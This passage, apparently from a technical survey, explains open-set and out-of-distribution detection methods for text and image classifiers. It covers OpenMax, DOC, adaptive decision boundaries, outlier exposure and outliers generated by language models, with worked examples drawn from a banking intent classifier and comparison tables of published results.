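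The last step of this argument works only if the top logit is positive. Suppose the logits are −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9, with "balance" the highest, and the outlier probability is 1. OpenMax moves the whole top logit to "unknown", which leaves "balance" at 0 and "unknown" at −3. The probability of "balance" rises from 0.73 to 0.94, and the system accepts a message that is as far from the class as the curve can register. The top logit may usually be positive in practice, but the training loss does not guarantee this, just as it does not guarantee a low energy.

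Even with positive logits, the bound applies only in logit space, as Bendale and Boult state. It does not limit which texts the classifier accepts, because very different texts can have the same logits. If "Transfer me to a human" has the same logits as an ordinary transfer request, its distance from the class average is close to zero and OpenMax accepts it.

### The test on 80,000 images

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network that is about 57% accurate on its 1,000 known classes. The test set had 50,000 images from the known classes, 15,000 from 360 categories that the network had not seen, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network, which cannot reject anything.

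OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for an older open-set method based on a linear classifier and applied to the same logits. Its lead over thresholded softmax was much smaller, with the plotted F-measures of both methods between roughly 0.56 and 0.60.

Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, which are crafted so that a network assigns them to a class with near certainty. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejected these much better than it rejected photographs of unknown classes. The gain of 3,450 images therefore probably overstates the advantage on ordinary unknown inputs, such as messages to a bank, which people rarely craft to fool a classifier.

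### OpenMax on text

Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita (2017), in *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted OpenMax to newsgroup posts and Amazon product reviews. Their classifier was a one-layer convolutional network on fixed word2vec vectors. Because they had far fewer classes than ImageNet, they represented each class by the ten examples nearest its centre instead of a single average, and used the mean distance to these ten.

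They also changed the rejection rule. Each Weibull curve gives a probability that the text belongs to the class, and the probability of "unknown" is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities over all known classes. If the three banking classes had probabilities of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, "unknown" would have the highest probability, 0.50. They used voting to combine two versions of this detector, each with a different distance measure, with an isolation forest, a method that looks for points that random splits easily separate from the rest.

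The table gives F-scores for tests with 20 classes. The comparison method, Nearest Centroid Class, represents each class by the centres of its dense regions.

| Known classes | Newsgroups: Prakhya and colleagues | Newsgroups: Nearest Centroid Class | Amazon: Prakhya and colleagues | Amazon: Nearest Centroid Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.635 | 0.648 | 0.606 |
| 10 | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.603 | 0.657 |
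| 15 | 0.685 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.702 |
| 20 (nothing to reject) | 0.787 | 0.884 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The adapted OpenMax did better with 5 known classes and worse with 10 or 15. Part of its deficit on newsgroups has little to do with unknown classes, because it was also well behind when all 20 groups were known. The rejection rule may have contributed, because the membership probabilities can sum to more than 1, and adding more classes leaves less probability for "unknown".

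These results are only indirect evidence about OpenMax. Prakhya and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers and did not test OpenMax in its original form, so the effect of each change is unclear. Shu and colleagues also applied OpenMax to a text network as a baseline for DOC.

### Near unknowns, tuning and few classes

OpenMax has particular trouble with near unknowns. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, the network mistook a subway train, an unknown class, for a tram. Softmax gave "tram" a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised it to 0.64. Related classes produce similar patterns of logits, so the input's distance from the class average is small. A bank's classifier would probably have the same difficulty with "freeze account" if "account blocked" were a known class. Bendale and Boult accept that distance will miss some of these inputs, so they also keep a threshold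 on the highest probability.

OpenMax also makes the opposite error. It rejected a photograph of a mushroom that softmax had classified correctly with a probability of 0.9991.

Another difficulty with OpenMax is choosing its settings. Bendale and Boult suggest trying combinations of the tail size, the number of revised classes and the threshold on a mixture of training images and sample unknowns. An operator who uses weather questions as the sample unknowns may choose settings that miss unusual banking requests. An operator can set a threshold for MSP using known examples alone.

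The best settings also vary. In the original experiments, a larger tail led to more rejections of both known and unknown images, and overall performance fell once the tail size exceeded 20. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) found that accuracy on unknown handwritten digits kept improving up to a tail size of 60, while large tails worked poorly on a more varied set of handwritten symbols. The OpenMax code in pytorch-ood, a library of detection methods, defaults to a tail size of 25 and revises 10 classes, so the second default must be lowered for a classifier with fewer than ten classes. *GHOST*, a later method for images, avoids such settings by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class's features.

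Text classifiers often have few classes, so OpenMax has few logits to compare. To pass as a known class, an unknown input must roughly match that class's average logits, of which there are 1,000 on ImageNet but only two in a two-class sentiment classifier. The classification head of a BERT model with three classes turns a representation of 768 numbers into three logits, so the representation can change in at least 765 independent directions without affecting them. If an unknown message differs from a balance request only in those directions, it gets the same logits, and OpenMax can't distinguish the two.

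Prakhya and colleagues got good results with few known classes, which seems to be evidence against this. They attribute the results to the network's ability to separate a small number of classes, and their plots for models with two known classes do show distinct clusters. But unknown texts do not necessarily fall in the gap between two known classes, even when that gap is clear.

### MetaMax and generative OpenMax

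To make better use of limited data, *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops the class averages and fits each Weibull curve directly to logits. For the "balance" curve, it would use the logits that all balance requests in the training data produce for the other classes. With ten classes, 100 balance requests yield 900 logits, compared with 100 distances in OpenMax.

On four image collections, using DenseNet, MetaMax had F1 scores between 0.683 and 0.846, OpenMax between 0.627 and 0.815, and plain softmax between 0.512 and 0.682. But softmax was a weak baseline because its curve for detecting unknown images was no better than guessing, so the comparison does not show that either method beats softmax with a good threshold.

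MetaMax does not solve the problem of few classes. It keeps the top logit unchanged and builds the "unknown" logit only from the runners-up. For the message with logits (6, 2, 1), the "unknown" logit is at most 3, so MetaMax accepts the message regardless of the curves. With two known classes, it can never reject a message whose top logit is positive.

Generative OpenMax creates artificial examples of the unknown classes that the training data lacks. Ge and colleagues train an image generator on the known classes and then give it mixtures of their codes, such as part "3" and part "5". They keep the generated images that an ordinary classifier does not assign to the main class in the mixture. They then train a new network with these images as an additional class and apply OpenMax's calibration to it.

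Adding artificial examples of unknown classes to OpenMax's training raised accuracy on unknown digits and symbols by nearly 10 percentage points at the best threshold. The examples may have mattered more than the Weibull curves, since on digits a plain softmax network trained with the same examples was competitive with OpenMax. Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement on natural photographs. The generator blended classes into unrealistic objects or fell back on a single class, and Ge and colleagues suggest that these images were too implausible to stand in for real unknown classes.

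## DOC and its one-vs-rest sigmoids

OpenMax corrects a classifier's logits after training. DOC (Deep Open Classification), which Shu and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the classifier's final step instead. It drops the softmax and passes each logit through its own sigmoid function:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each probability depends on a single logit, so the probabilities need not sum to 1 and can all be low. Two messages with logits (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) and (−3.0, −4.5, −4.9) have the same softmax probabilities, but their sigmoids are (0.88, 0.62, 0.52) and (0.05, 0.01, 0.01). With a threshold of 0.5, DOC accepts the first message and rejects the second.

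### Training each class against the rest

DOC treats a task with *m* known classes as *m* yes-or-no questions. For the "balance" sigmoid, balance requests are the positive examples, and the training texts of every other known class are the negative ones. All the sigmoids share one network, which DOC trains by minimising the sum of their losses. For training texts *x<sub>j</sub>* with classes *y<sub>j</sub>*, the total is

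$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{y_j}(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq y_j}\log\bigl(1-p_i(x_j)\bigr)\Big]$$

Unlike the softmax loss, the one-vs-rest loss changes when a constant is added to every logit. Suppose one balance request has logits of (5, 1, 0) for "balance", "transfer" and "lost card", and another has (2, −2, −3). The softmax loss is 0.02 for both. The one-vs-rest loss is 2.01 for the first and 0.30 for the second, because the first also gets a probability of 0.73 for "transfer" and 0.50 for "lost card". Training therefore pushes the logits of wrong classes below zero, not just below the top logit.

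DOC rejects a text if every class's probability is below that class's threshold. Otherwise it picks the class with the highest probability. When thresholds differ between classes, DOC can pick a class whose probability is below its threshold. Suppose "balance" has a probability of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.90, while "transfer" has a probability of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. DOC does not reject the text, because "transfer" passes its threshold, but it assigns the text to "balance", which has the higher probability.

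### The fitted threshold

The default threshold for a sigmoid is 0.5. Most members of a class score far above that, which leaves a gap that unknown texts can fall into. Shu and colleagues therefore fit a higher threshold for each class:

1. Collect the probabilities that the network gives to the class's own training texts.
2. Mirror each one around 1, so that 0.90 gets a partner at 1.10. The partners are not probabilities, but they complete a bell curve centred on 1.
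3. Estimate the standard deviation *σ* of the originals and partners together.
4. Set the threshold to *t* = max(0.5, 1 − 3*σ*).

Suppose four balance requests have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. Their distances from 1 are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, and the average of the squared distances is 0.0034. This gives a *σ* of about 0.058 and a threshold of about 0.83. DOC then rejects a text scored 0.80, which the default threshold would accept.

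If the probabilities followed half a bell curve, only about 0.3% of the class would fall below the threshold. Real probabilities may not follow that curve, and the fit is sensitive to outliers. For example, a fifth training text with a wrong label and a probability of 0.30 would raise *σ* to 0.32 and return the threshold to 0.5.

Overfitting causes the opposite problem. If the network has memorised its training texts and gives them all 0.999, the threshold becomes 0.997, and DOC rejects a new balance request that scores 0.99. Jang and Kim (2020) warn in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* that networks with sigmoid outputs are prone to this kind of overfitting. Estimating *σ* on held-out texts from the known classes would be safer.

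### Results on newsgroups and product reviews

Shu and colleagues used a small convolutional network on word2vec vectors. They tested it on 20 Newsgroups and on Amazon reviews of 50 product types, where the task is to name the type.

DOC's main text baseline was cbsSVM, from *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016). It computes a centre for each class and describes every document by ten measures of its similarity to that centre. A support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two groups, then separates the class from the rest. Because the features are similarities to a centre, the boundary is roughly a ball around the class. The method rejects a document if no class reaches a probability of 0.5.

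The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent.

| Test | Known classes | cbsSVM | OpenMax | DOC, threshold 0.5 | DOC, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 25% | 59.3 | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 50% | 70.1 | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 75% | 72.0 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 100% | 85.2 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| 50-class reviews | 25% | 55.7 | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
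| 50-class reviews | 50% | 61.5 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 50-class reviews | 75% | 58.6 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| 50-class reviews | 100% | 63.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

With the fitted threshold, DOC beat both older methods in every test. But the comparison with OpenMax is not quite fair. Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default settings, including a tail size of 20, which Bendale and Boult had chosen for images. Tuning OpenMax requires sample unknowns, and the test provided none, so its scores are for an untuned method. DOC does not need such samples, which is a practical advantage. The experiment also lacks a softmax network with a simple threshold on the MSP, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the sigmoids.

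The fitted threshold helped most when few classes were known. With 25% of classes known, it added 6.4 points on newsgroups and 10.1 on reviews. With 75% of the newsgroups known, it lowered the score from 87.4 to 86.2. Most test texts then belong to known classes, so a stricter threshold can wrongly reject more known texts and correctly reject fewer unknown ones.

*Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which shares all three of DOC's authors, reports the same pattern on product descriptions from 100 classes. With 25 known classes, fitting raised the original network's macro-F1 from 55.0 to 76.8. When an encoder trained on 1,000 other product classes replaced the network's feature layers, fitting raised the score only from 75.1 to 80.8. With 75 known classes, fitting lowered the score of this stronger version from 88.3 to 87.9.

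### What "the rest" leaves out

The negative examples in one-vs-rest training all come from other known classes, and none of them penalises the network for relying on the word "transfer". "Transfer me to a human" can therefore get a high probability for the "transfer" class.

Fei and Liu showed how much the choice of negatives matters. They trained cbsSVM on two newsgroups and tested it on ten. One of the two, *comp.windows.x*, covers the X Window System, a graphical interface for Unix. When the second known class was a group about Microsoft Windows, the F1 score was 0.57 for *comp.windows.x* and 0.67 for rejection. When the second class was a group about cars, the scores fell to 0.37 and 0.28. If the known classes are very different, a loose boundary is enough to separate them, and it also lets in unknown texts. DOC too uses the other known classes as negatives, so it is probably especially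 prone to accepting unknown texts when its known classes are few and very different.

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty…*, 2020) changed the loss but kept the network, so their results give a better idea of what the sigmoids contribute. For classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one-vs-rest training raised AUROC from 73% to 84% for detecting images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and from 70% to 89% for detecting house numbers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose much less, from 80.0% to 80.2% for CIFAR-10 images and from 64% to 67% for house numbers.

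Padhy and colleagues also trained a small BERT model on the requests in CLINC150. One-vs-rest training left accuracy on known classes about the same (90.7%, against 90.2% with softmax), but the model was poor at separating known from out-of-scope requests at high confidence.

### Does DOC limit open space risk?

Shu and colleagues argue that the sigmoid layer reduces open space risk and that the fitted thresholds reduce it further, though the thresholds do so only in a weak sense. A sigmoid exceeds *t* exactly when its logit exceeds log(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 1.6 for 0.83. The logit is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden representation, so the boundary is a flat plane. Raising the threshold moves the plane away from the origin, but the accepted region is still unbounded.

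In the one-feature example from the first section, where the class lies between 10 and 20, raising the cut-off from 5 to 9 lowers the open space risk only from 85/95 to 81/91. Both are about 0.89, because nearly all of the open space lies above 20.

A text with a "balance" logit of 1.4 has a probability of 0.80, and DOC rejects it at a threshold of 0.83. If the offset in the final layer is zero, multiplying the text's representation by ten raises the logit to 14 and the probability to 0.999999. DOC then accepts the text, even though its new representation may be much farther from that of every balance request. Jang and Kim likewise object that a threshold on a single sigmoid layer accepts regions that contain no members of the class. They instead give each class its own small network, whose boundary can curve.

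DOC rejects representations for which every logit is low. Softmax without a threshold rejects nothing, so DOC accepts less space than an ordinary classifier. The unbounded part of the region it accepts matters only if real texts land there. In Shu and colleagues' tests, cbsSVM had a closed boundary but still scored lower than DOC, probably because its word-count features were weaker.

### Adaptive decision boundaries

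Later methods combined closed boundaries with stronger representations. The adaptive decision boundary (ADB), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, puts a ball around each known class. It first trains BERT with an ordinary softmax loss, then averages the representations of each class's training texts to get a centre *c<sub>k</sub>*. It then keeps the network fixed and learns a radius Δ<sub>*k*</sub> for each class. ADB rejects a text outside every ball and assigns any other text to the class with the nearest centre.

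Too small a ball excludes known texts, and too large a ball lets in unknown ones. The loss for the radii penalises training texts outside the ball by their distance beyond the boundary, and those inside by their distance short of it. For representations *h<sub>j</sub>*, the two cases combine into an absolute value:

$$L_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl|\,\lVert h_j-c_{y_j}\rVert-\Delta_{y_j}\Bigr|$$

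Suppose five balance requests lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from their centre. A radius of 3 gives an average loss of 2.2, a radius of 4 gives 2.4 and a radius of 10 gives 6.0. The best radius is 3, the median distance, which leaves two of the five requests outside. In general, this loss is lowest when about half of each class's training texts are outside the ball, even though the boundary should contain the class.

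ADB's published results cannot come from balls that tight. If half of a class's test texts fell outside its ball, recall would be at most 50% and F1 at most 67. With 75% of the classes in CLINC150 known, ADB had an average F1 of 88.6 on them. Zhang and colleagues also describe the learned balls as containing most known texts. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain this. If it stays on while the radii are learned, it scatters the representations and makes the balls larger than necessary for test representations, which are computed without dropout.

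A much simpler rule works about as well. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set each radius so that the ball covered a chosen share of the class's training texts. On CLINC150, balls that covered all of them had macro-F1 scores of 80.1, 86.6 and 89.3 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the classes known, compared with 79.2, 85.8 and 88.8 for ADB. The comparison is not exact, because the fixed balls benefited from a different training method, which pulls texts of the same class together. Balls that covered only 80% of the training texts scored about 72 in all three settings, so a tight boundary can lower the score considerably.

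Modeling a class as a ball also means assuming that it spreads equally in every direction. Zou and colleagues' own method replaces the balls with ellipsoids, which can be long in one direction and narrow in another.

### DOC as a baseline

ADB's advantage over DOC varies widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on BERT in a 2020 paper. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on TEXTOIR, a software platform for such tests, as did Zou and colleagues in 2025. The table gives macro-F1 on Banking77, CLINC150 and StackOverflow, a set of technical question titles in 20 classes.

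| Dataset | Known classes | DOC, 2020 | ADB, 2020 | DOC, 2022 | ADB, 2022 | DOC, 2025 | ADB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 25% | 58.0 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 73.1 | 80.9 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 83.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| CLINC150 | 25% | 66.4 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 78.3 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
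| CLINC150 | 75% | 83.6 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 47.7 | 80.8 | 57.3 | 79.9 | 45.8 | 80.2 |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 62.8 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 85.5 | 64.9 | 84.7 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 75.1 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.1 |

ADB's scores agree to within about 2 points across the three papers, while DOC's differ by as much as 14. The gap is wider for rejection alone. With 75% of the StackOverflow classes known, DOC's F1 on unknown texts was 16.8 in 2020 and 65.3 in 2022. DOC's threshold depends on how closely the network fits its training texts, so small differences in training may change it a lot. So a new method's lead over DOC in one paper is weak evidence unless that paper's DOC scores roughly match those in other papers.

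Some later methods kept DOC's threshold but dropped its sigmoids. *Text Classification with Novelty Detection* (Qin, Hu and Liu, 2020) trained a network to judge whether two texts belong to the same class. It compared each new text with stored examples and used DOC's Gaussian fitting to decide when to reject. When three of ten classes of Chinese news were known, its best version had a macro-F1 of 81.8, compared with 66.6 for DOC.

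DOC remains a standard baseline and is hard to beat when many classes are known. Among the ten methods in Zou and colleagues' comparison, it came second on both Banking77 and CLINC150 when 75% of the classes were known, trailing the ellipsoid method by only 0.02 points on Banking77. Macro-F1 gives rejection little weight in those tests, but DOC was also slightly ahead of ADB in accuracy, which counts every unknown text. With 25% of the StackOverflow classes known, however, DOC scored 45.8 and the ellipsoid method scored 84.4.

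## Outlier exposure

DOC and ADB train only on known classes, so their training data contains no texts that they should reject. Outlier exposure adds such texts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a large collection of texts that belong to none of the known classes, such as sentences from Wikipedia. They train the classifier to give all the known classes equal probability on these texts. The anomaly score can still be based on the MSP, which should now be low for other unknown texts.

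### The extra loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{known}}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i(x')\Bigr]$$

The first average is the ordinary softmax loss on texts *x* from the known classes, where *y* is the correct class. The second average is over auxiliary texts *x′*, called outliers, which need no labels. It is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution, which gives each of the *m* known classes probability 1/*m*, and the classifier's output. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the second average.

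If the banking assistant, with its three known classes, receives a Wikipedia sentence about a cathedral, the extra loss is 3.08 for an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 1.45 for (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). The lowest possible extra loss is 1.10, when each class gets a probability of one third.

The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is *p<sub>i</sub>* − 1/3. For the confident output, the derivatives are 0.65, −0.32 and −0.32, so a training step lowers the top logit and raises the other two. For the flat output, all three derivatives are zero, so the extra loss does not change the logits.

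Outlier exposure also works with classifiers that give each class a separate probability, as DOC does. Training then lowers all of these probabilities on outliers. On CIFAR-10 images, this raised such a classifier's average AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below the 97.8% of a softmax classifier with outlier exposure.

### Results on text

For text, Hendrycks and colleagues used two-layer GRUs, small recurrent networks that read a text word by word. They trained each network for five passes through its training data, then fine-tuned a copy with outlier exposure for two more. The outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They set *λ* to 1 so that accuracy on the known classes would hardly change.

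The known classes were the 20 newsgroups, the 50 question types of TREC, or positive and negative film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). FPR90 in the table is the share of known texts wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to flag 90% of the unknown ones.

| Known classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure | FPR90, MSP | FPR90, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
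| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These are large gains, and they come from a cheap change to training. But all the unknown texts came from foreign datasets, and none from withheld classes. Each figure is an average over ten sources:

- single sentences from the SNLI sentence pairs
- IMDB film reviews
- image captions from Multi30K
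- English sentences from the WMT16 translation test set
- Yelp restaurant reviews
- the five parts of the English Web Treebank: answers to questions, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and weblogs

The paper's appendix prints slightly better averages for SST, but the ten individual results there average to the figures in the table.

### A new class or a new source?

A classifier can reduce the extra loss without learning anything about classes. If every Wikipedia sentence ended in a full stop and no banking request did, the network could just check for the full stop. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about such cues and report that preprocessing the outliers to resemble the training data significantly improved detection.

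None of the ten test sources is Wikipedia, so the classifiers learned more than how to recognise Wikipedia text. Replacing WikiText-2 with books from Project Gutenberg also changed the average AUROC on SST only slightly, from 89.3% to 90.1%. A more plausible concern is that the network learns to recognise its own training source and gives low-confidence predictions for all other text.

IMDB and SST both consist of positive and negative film reviews, so for an SST classifier, IMDB reviews are a background shift with no new class. Plain MSP barely distinguished the two, with an AUROC of 54.3%. Outlier exposure raised this to 85.9%, and it raised the AUROC for Yelp reviews from 54.2% to 92.7%. These count as improvements in OOD detection, but an open-set classifier should normally accept such reviews.

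### Near unknowns

Withheld classes are a better test because their texts come from the same source as those of the known classes. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, ran this test with BERT on four datasets: TREC-10 (questions), AGNews (news topics), Emotion (tweets) and TACRED (relations between two entities in a sentence). The table gives AUROC for plain training and for outlier exposure with either Wikipedia text or real examples of the withheld classes as outliers.

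| Training | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia outliers | 85.0% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 46.2% | 74.6% |
| Real examples of the withheld classes | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 89.0% | 96.7% |

Wikipedia outliers raised the average by only 3.5 points, compared with 15 to 28 points in the tests on foreign datasets. The two experiments also used different networks and datasets, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to near unknowns alone. But the last row shows that the loss works well on BERT when the outliers come from the unknown classes. A real system would not have those examples, since the classes would then be known.

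Outlier exposure can also do little to help image classifiers detect unknowns that resemble the known classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 images only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a scene classifier, AUROC on 69 new scene categories rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. The gain was larger for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, from 87.9% to 93.3%, so ordinary outliers sometimes help with near unknowns too.

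Training on Wikipedia sentences as outliers would help a bank's classifier little. If "account blocked" is a known class and "freeze account" is not, few Wikipedia sentences resemble either. The classifier can assign similar probabilities to every known class for all the Wikipedia sentences and still confidently put a "freeze account" request in a known class.

### Mixing and perturbing known texts

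One answer is to manufacture outliers that lie closer to the known classes. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, mix the representations of two training texts from different known classes:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta\,h_b + (1-\theta)\,h_a$$

The method creates each outlier by taking a weighted average of the representations of two requests, with weights *θ* and 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If representations had only two numbers, a balance request at (4, 0) and a transfer request at (0, 4) would give an outlier at (2, 2) for *θ* = 0.5. The outlier is a vector with no corresponding text, so the method can produce thousands of them with little computation.

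Zhan and colleagues add an "unknown" class instead of training the classifier to give a flat output. They train this class on the mixtures and on ordinary text from other datasets, and reject an input when that class gets the highest probability, so the method needs no threshold. They tested it on CLINC150 with some classes withheld, and kept all 1,200 of the dataset's labelled out-of-scope queries for the test set. The table gives F1 on unknown inputs for each kind of outlier.

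| Known classes | Ordinary text only | Mixtures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 28.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 48.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

The ordinary text was a pool of about half a million sentences from SQuAD 2.0 (a question-answering dataset), Yelp and IMDB. Used alone, it was a poor substitute for unknown requests. The test puts this text at some disadvantage, because a threshold on the probability of the known classes might have caught some of the requests that the "unknown" class missed.

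Every mixture lies on the straight line between two known texts, so mixtures provide outliers between the classes but none beyond them. In the two-number example, no mixture can reach (8, 0) or (−3, −3). Ordinary text may cover some of the space that mixtures miss, which would explain why combining the two works best.

A mixture can also lie inside a known class. With *θ* = 0.02, the example gives (3.92, 0.08), which is almost exactly the balance request but is labeled "unknown". When Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 mixtures for every 100 known texts, accuracy on a set of banking queries fell markedly, and they suspect this overlap was the cause.

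Their results do not show a consistent advantage over ADB, which needs no outliers. With 25% of the classes known, their macro-F1 on CLINC150 was 80.7, compared with 77.2 to 79.2 for ADB in the papers discussed earlier. On StackOverflow it was 65.6, compared with about 80 for ADB. *DROID* (2025) still uses this approach. It combines mixtures with SQuAD 2.0 sentences, typically in equal numbers, and tunes the proportion by experiment.

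Perturbing known examples has worked less well. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used them as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. For text, Xu and colleagues object that changing a single word can alter the meaning unpredictably. Changing "send money to my sister" to "send money to my landlord" leaves the class the same, while changing "send" to "borrow" may create a new one. A program that swaps words at random cannot distinguish these cases.

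### Outliers written by language models

A language model can write whole texts that resemble the training data but belong to other classes. The method of Xu and colleagues, called CoNAL, has three steps:

1. Give GPT-3 the names of the known classes and have it continue the list. Remove synonyms of known classes with a thesaurus.
2. Show a smaller model, GPT-J, one example from each known class and have it write an example of a new class. Repeat this 100,000 times.
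3. Train the classifier to be less confident on the generated texts than on the known ones.

For a bank, the first step might add "freeze account" to the list, and the second might produce "Please put a hold on my account until Monday".

Texts generated to serve as outliers are unreliable. When Xu and colleagues checked samples generated for AGNews, only 41% came from new classes, and about half belonged to known ones. Ordinary outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every known class on all of these texts, including those that belong to a known class. On TREC-10, whose training set has only 2,800 questions, training this way cut accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%.

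CoNAL therefore uses a gentler loss. For each pair of a known text *x* and a generated text *x′*, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{MSP}(x') - \text{MSP}(x)\bigr)$$

The loss requires only that generated texts have a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP) than known ones. If the known text has an MSP of 0.90 and the generated text has 0.60, the penalty is zero, although outlier exposure would still push the 0.60 down. If the generated text has an MSP of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. A mislabelled text therefore does less damage than it would under outlier exposure. Accuracy on the known classes fell by less than 0.2 points on every dataset.

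CoNAL raised the average AUROC on withheld classes to 79.4%, compared with 71.1% with plain training and 74.6% with Wikipedia outliers. Its AUROC was 93.4% on Emotion but 50.9% on TACRED, about the same as guessing.

Guessing the names of the unknown classes does not seem to be the main difficulty. Xu and colleagues removed the true names from GPT-3's lists to avoid an unfair advantage. When they gave GPT-J the true names instead, average AUROC rose only to 80.6%, compared with 88.0% for real texts from those classes with the same loss. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from the quality of the generated examples.

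### Stronger generators in 2025

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a much stronger generator, Llama 3 70B. Their two classifiers were 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained with an extra class for outliers. One labelled comments from news sites (Civil Comments) as toxic or non-toxic. The other labelled chatbot answers as safe or as containing non-violent unethical behaviour, a category in the BeaverTails dataset.

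FPR95 in the table is the share of unknown texts the classifier accepts when it accepts 95% of known texts. The third column gives the best result among MSP, energy and two variants that alter the last layer's values, all applied to a classifier trained without outliers.

| Known texts | Unknown texts | Best score without outliers | Model-written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
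| Civil Comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Remarks about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | Python problems (MBPP) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
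| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Model-written outliers worked as well as real ones for far unknowns. They helped much less with other categories of harm from the same dataset, where the classifier still accepted more than half of the unknown texts. On the texts about sex, drugs and weapons, its accuracy on the known classes also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%.

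These figures are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle unknown inputs that nobody has anticipated, because the prompts describe the test data. Abbas and colleagues had Llama write maths problems to prepare for GSM8K and film reviews to prepare for SST-2. The maths prompt required four hash marks before the final answer, as in GSM8K, so the classifier could learn to look for the marks. The experiment shows that a language model can save an operator the work of collecting outliers once the operator knows what to expect.

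In one test, a classifier trained on generated maths problems and generated remarks about minorities also rejected the Python problems perfectly, although it had seen no generated code. But code, like maths problems, is very unlike a news comment, so the classifier generalised only from one kind of very different text to another.

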